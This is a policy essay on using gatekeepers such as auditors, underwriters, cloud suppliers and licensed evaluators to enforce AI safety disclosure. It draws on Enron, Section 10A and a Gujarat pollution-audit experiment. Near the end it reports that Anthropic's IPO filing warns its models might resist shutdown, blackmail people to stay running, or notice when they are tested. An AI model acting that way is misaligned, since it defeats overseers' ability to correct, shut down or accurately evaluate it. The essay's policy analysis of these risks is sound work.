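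2. Unless the matter is clearly trivial, the auditor tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
3. If the breach materially affects the accounts and neither management nor the board puts it right, the auditor may have to qualify its opinion or resign. In that case it must first report its conclusions to the full board.
4. The board has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, and to send the auditor a copy of the notice.
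5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. Resigning doesn't release it from this duty.

Although private parties can't sue the auditor over what it says in the report, auditors and boards rarely reach the last two steps. The Government Accountability Office counted only about 30 reports to the SEC in the law's first seven years. This may be because boards usually act once an auditor threatens to go further, or because auditors avoid concluding that a client has broken the law.

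A missing safety report would fall under Section 10A, which covers violations of any law. But California's maximum fine of $1 million is about 0.003% of the $33.24 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). An auditor would tell the audit committee and need not do more. New York's filing rule might matter more, since a developer that breaks it cannot legally operate in the state, and losing its customers there would show in its accounts.

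### The bank behind a prospectus

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the company's filing contains a materially false statement or leaves out something important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. An underwriter can escape liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe the filing was accurate. Its liability normally can't exceed the price of the shares it sold.

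An underwriter, unlike the ship insurers, has to show that it did some checking of its own. In 2004 a federal judge refused to dismiss claims against the banks that had sold bonds for WorldCom, a telephone company that had faked its profits. The banks argued that they had relied on audited accounts, but the judge held that they could not rely on those accounts if there were red flags. The banks settled for about $6 billion.

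### Enron's $52 million auditor

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited the Texas energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in late 2001. Enron had used partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. In November 2001 it admitted overstating its profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, of which $25 million was for the audit and $27 million was for consulting and other work. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might grow to $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. One of Andersen's internal experts had objected to Enron's accounting. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen removed the expert from work on Enron's questions.

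The $52 million was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have afforded to lose Enron. But the partner in charge of the audit depended on Enron, which was by far his most important client. A large gatekeeper can therefore appear independent of a customer even when the person making the decision depends on that customer. The sales manager for a cloud provider's largest AI account would be in a similar position.

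Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly all its employees.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their own auditors, but the act gave independent directors the job of hiring and paying them, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, and required the lead partner on an audit to be replaced after five years. It also created a board to inspect accounting firms, funded mostly by a levy on public companies. When the board's staff examined a selection of audits in 2023, they found that in 46% the auditor had lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The staff pick many riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

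### Why reputation was not enough

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, tried to explain in *Understanding Enron* (2002) and later articles why Andersen and others risked their reputations for a single client. Doing so would seem foolish for an accounting firm with thousands of clients.

He argued that by the end of the 1990s, auditors had less to fear from lawsuits. In 1994 the Supreme Court ended private suits against those who merely assist a securities fraud, and a year later the statute that created Section 10A also made fraud suits harder to bring. Auditors also had more to gain from pleasing their clients, because they were selling them more consulting. Consulting gave managers a discreet way to punish an auditor. Dismissing the auditor would have alarmed investors, but few people would notice a cancelled consulting contract. Finally, investors in a rapidly rising market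 paid little attention to who had checked the accounts.

In *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers*, Partnoy (2004) agrees that reputation doesn't protect investors well enough, and adds that a firm may rationally deplete its reputation, like any other asset, when the profit exceeds the loss.

Coffee proposed to make auditors pay when a client's accounts turned out to be false, whether or not they had been careless, up to a multiple of the highest annual revenue that the client had recently paid them. Suppose that a gatekeeper earns r a year from a client at a profit margin m, expects to keep the client for T more years by staying silent, and has a probability p of having to pay k times the annual revenue. Leaving aside reputation and interest, silence is unprofitable if

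p × k × r > m × r × T

With a 20% margin, ten more years of business and a multiple of ten, the probability has to exceed 20%. The revenue r cancels out, so the deterrent grows with the client's importance, which is the best feature of Coffee's proposal. A fixed fine, such as the one in SB 1047, deters less as the client gets bigger.

The standard objection to stricter liability is that auditors would charge more and drop risky clients, including honest ones, and that a very large award could bankrupt one of the four remaining big firms. Coffee himself raised this bankruptcy risk against Partnoy's alternative, which would have each gatekeeper cover a stated percentage of the client's liability, above a legal minimum. Some other scholars consider reputation sufficient, or would hold gatekeepers liable only for carelessness. Partnoy and Coffee answer that strict liability at least saves the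 courts from deciding how careful an auditor should have been.

### Gujarat's experiment with pollution auditors

Both proposals let the company choose its auditor. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of removing that choice. Since 1996 Gujarat has required many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The regulator can close a factory that pollutes too much. Auditors competed for business, and the usual fee was too low to pay for proper measurements.

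Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, left 240 under the old rules and moved 233, chosen at random, to new ones:

1. The experimenters assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover real measurements.
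3. Engineers from independent technical institutions visited a random sample of the factories soon afterwards and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

The engineers also repeated measurements at factories under the old system to check how honest the auditors were. Many auditors had reported readings just below the legal limit. For soot and dust from chimneys, auditors reported 7% of the factories over the limit, while the engineers found 59%. Across the pollutants compared, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to file such a reading.

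Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the rules must have changed their behaviour. Factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations at the end of the experiment. This was a modest drop compared with the wide differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

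This is the best evidence on the conflict of interest, because the researchers assigned the rules at random and measured actual pollution independently of the auditors. But they introduced the changes as a package, so we can't separate the effect of randomly assigning auditors from the effects of the payment changes and repeat checks. In a related experiment in Gujarat, the same team roughly doubled the number of routine government inspections and found little effect on pollution. Better information seems to have helped more than extra visits. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its auditors in 2015.

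### Suppliers that own part of their customers

American rules bar an accounting firm from owning even one share in a company it audits. Computing suppliers have no such restriction, and some own large stakes in the AI labs they serve. The table's figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic come from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, and those for Anthropic's minimum spending with the three cloud companies come from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

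| Supplier | Laboratory | Investment | What the laboratory has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | 14.7%, and notes that could in principle raise this to 23.8% | At least $110 billion of cloud services by 2036 |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% | At least $114.5 billion by 2033 |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% in October 2025, before later funding rounds diluted it | $250 billion of cloud services |
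| Microsoft | Anthropic | Part of a $26 billion share purchase in November 2026 | At least $44.9 billion |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | $30 billion, agreed in February 2026 | Nvidia chips, largely through cloud companies |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | $10 billion of the same $26 billion purchase | Up to $86 billion of rented Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies |

Nvidia and Google each accounted for $10 billion of the $26 billion purchase, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian report that cites TechCrunch. The other buyers included the chip companies AMD, Broadcom and Micron, and an arm of the foundry TSMC. Broadcom is also a lender. According to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), that debt covers the rent on Anthropic's chips, so Broadcom would endanger its own loan if it cut Anthropic off.

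Several cloud companies depend on laboratories far more than Andersen depended on Enron. Anthropic's commitments average about $11 billion a year to Amazon, or 9% of Amazon's 2025 cloud revenue, and around $16 billion a year to Google, or more than a quarter of Google's 2025 cloud revenue. Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion in future business that its commercial customers had contracted for by the end of 2025. OpenAI might never pay its full share if it runs short of money, but the contracts give Microsoft a strong reason to want it to succeed.

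The conflict is worse when the gatekeeper also owns shares in the company it checks. Asianet Newsable calculates that each $1 change in Anthropic's share price is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon. Anthropic first sold its shares at $83. If a report to the regulator lowered that price by 5%, Amazon would lose nearly $8 billion on paper, far more than the $10 million at which SB 1047 would have capped its fines.

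These investments are mostly in American laboratories, which California and New York can regulate directly. A foreign developer that ignores these states' letters probably doesn't have Amazon as a shareholder, but it might be a smaller provider's main customer, as Microsoft was for CoreWeave in 2024, when it supplied 62% of CoreWeave's revenue. This conflict of interest means Kraakman's second condition, weak private incentives, clearly holds for these suppliers. The conflict also makes their detection less reliable, because a provider could find reasons not to look.

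### A supplier with the standing to insist

Large investors and suppliers can also make demands that an auditor can't. Van Loo's enforcer-firms are effective because their partners depend on them, and an AI laboratory can't quickly replace Amazon. According to Hindustan Times, 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer, keep a fee and pass on the rest. A cloud company could refuse to offer a new model until its developer had filed the required reports, and the developer would immediately lose sales.

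Suppliers already attach conditions to their funding. Amazon will release up to $15 billion to Anthropic in $5 billion steps as the laboratory reaches targets for computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Lawyers could easily add safety disclosure to these conditions. But the current targets reward growth, and a supplier that earns more as its customer grows has little reason to add a condition that might slow that growth.

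The investors also have less formal power than one might expect from the size of their stakes. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes, and Amazon has no board seat or board observer. Amazon could threaten to withhold service only if its cloud contract or the law allowed it to.

Microsoft and OpenAI tried a closer arrangement, a joint safety board meant to approve important releases. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 with users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft, which as OpenAI's supplier was in a position to insist on safety checks, first denied skipping this one and later confirmed it.

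The argument is strongest when the law requires every provider to see the same filing. Amazon's sales staff could then tell Anthropic that they have no choice, and a competitor couldn't win the contract by asking fewer questions.

### Outside evaluators for AI models

An evaluator that only tests models has no chips to sell, but it still needs clients. Two federal proposals would include such evaluators in federal law.

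The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an annual audit of whether they follow their own published framework, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the office of the bill's co-author, Representative Lori Trahan. The largest developers, probably about five companies, would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The Commerce Department would set minimum standards for these organisations' technical skills and independence, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that there would be rules on conflicts of interest. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the department within 72 hours.

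Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill in the autumn. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a report by Politico, describes a bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

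| | Section 10A | FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the checker | The company, through independent directors | The developer apparently chooses, and presumably pays | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
| What the checker must report | Breaches of law that materially affect the accounts and that the company has not put right | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control |
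| Who receives the report | The board first, then the SEC | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Department |
| Deadline | One business day for the board, then one for the auditor | 72 hours | 72 hours after the assessment |

The two AI proposals would inform the government sooner than Section 10A does, because the evaluator doesn't have to wait for the board. But their emergency reports cover only dangers, so a developer that refused to publish a safety framework would not trigger either duty unless it was also about to cause a disaster. The FRONTIER Act's annual audit would cover this gap better, but only if the developer hired an auditor.

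Anthropic's rule on payment would do little about the main conflict. Nobody had to pay Gujarat's auditors a bonus for a clean report, because they knew they might lose next year's contract if they reported honestly. Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, praises it for building a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition could help if developers chose the most skilled verifiers, but in Gujarat it pushed fees too low to cover an honest audit. The top of the market would also have only about five clients, so a verifier might depend on one developer for nearly all its income.

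Congress could copy Gujarat's design with modest changes to either bill. The Commerce Department would collect fees from the developers, assign each developer a verifier at random from those with the right expertise, and send a second team to repeat some of the tests. Repeating a test should be easier than at a factory, because a developer can preserve an exact copy of a model, while a factory's emissions change by the hour. Judging the result is harder, because biological risk has no agreed unit of measurement, such as the milligrams used for dust. Developers might also object to a verifier that had recently worked for a competitor.

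A regulator can't assign cloud providers at random, because developers need to choose their own suppliers. But it could use chip sales or power readings in place of the engineers' second visit.

Neither proposal is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. Anthropic's bill was still a private draft in early November, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said on X that he thought Anthropic's draft was reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

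### Nvidia and the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which no court can enforce. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company.

Nvidia is unusual among the signatories because its main business is selling chips to the others. But the accord's main commitments concern how a company supervises itself, and an auditor that examines Nvidia's controls learns little about whether a customer has tested its model. A developer that never signed has no obligations under the accord. If the signatories had also agreed to supply only developers that accept an outside auditor, Nvidia would have become something like a gatekeeper, although without a legal duty.

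### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic has also made a disclosure for which other companies can be liable. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed publicly on 26 October 2026, lists Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley first among the underwriters. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The public offering raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal. If the filing turned out to be materially false, the underwriters together could owe at most roughly that sum under Section 11.

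Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page IPO filing describes risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns that its models might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In an earlier draft, Anthropic conceded that models may notice when it is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety, as Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports.

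This is franker than most safety frameworks, but its purpose is to protect the company from lawsuits by warning investors about everything that could go wrong. A warning that a model might cause harm can hardly turn out to be false. A specific figure would expose the company more because it could be wrong. The draft gave no amount for safety spending, although Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of its research computing in a sample week in July. An underwriter could check such a figure against the cloud bills, but its duty covers only what the filing discloses or should disclose to investors, so it doesn't have to find out whether the safety tests were adequate.

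OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC in June, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic* reports. By late October it had postponed its listing until 2027, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. A company can keep such a draft secret until shortly before it starts marketing its shares. A foreign developer that raises money privately or from its own government needs neither an American prospectus nor an underwriting bank.
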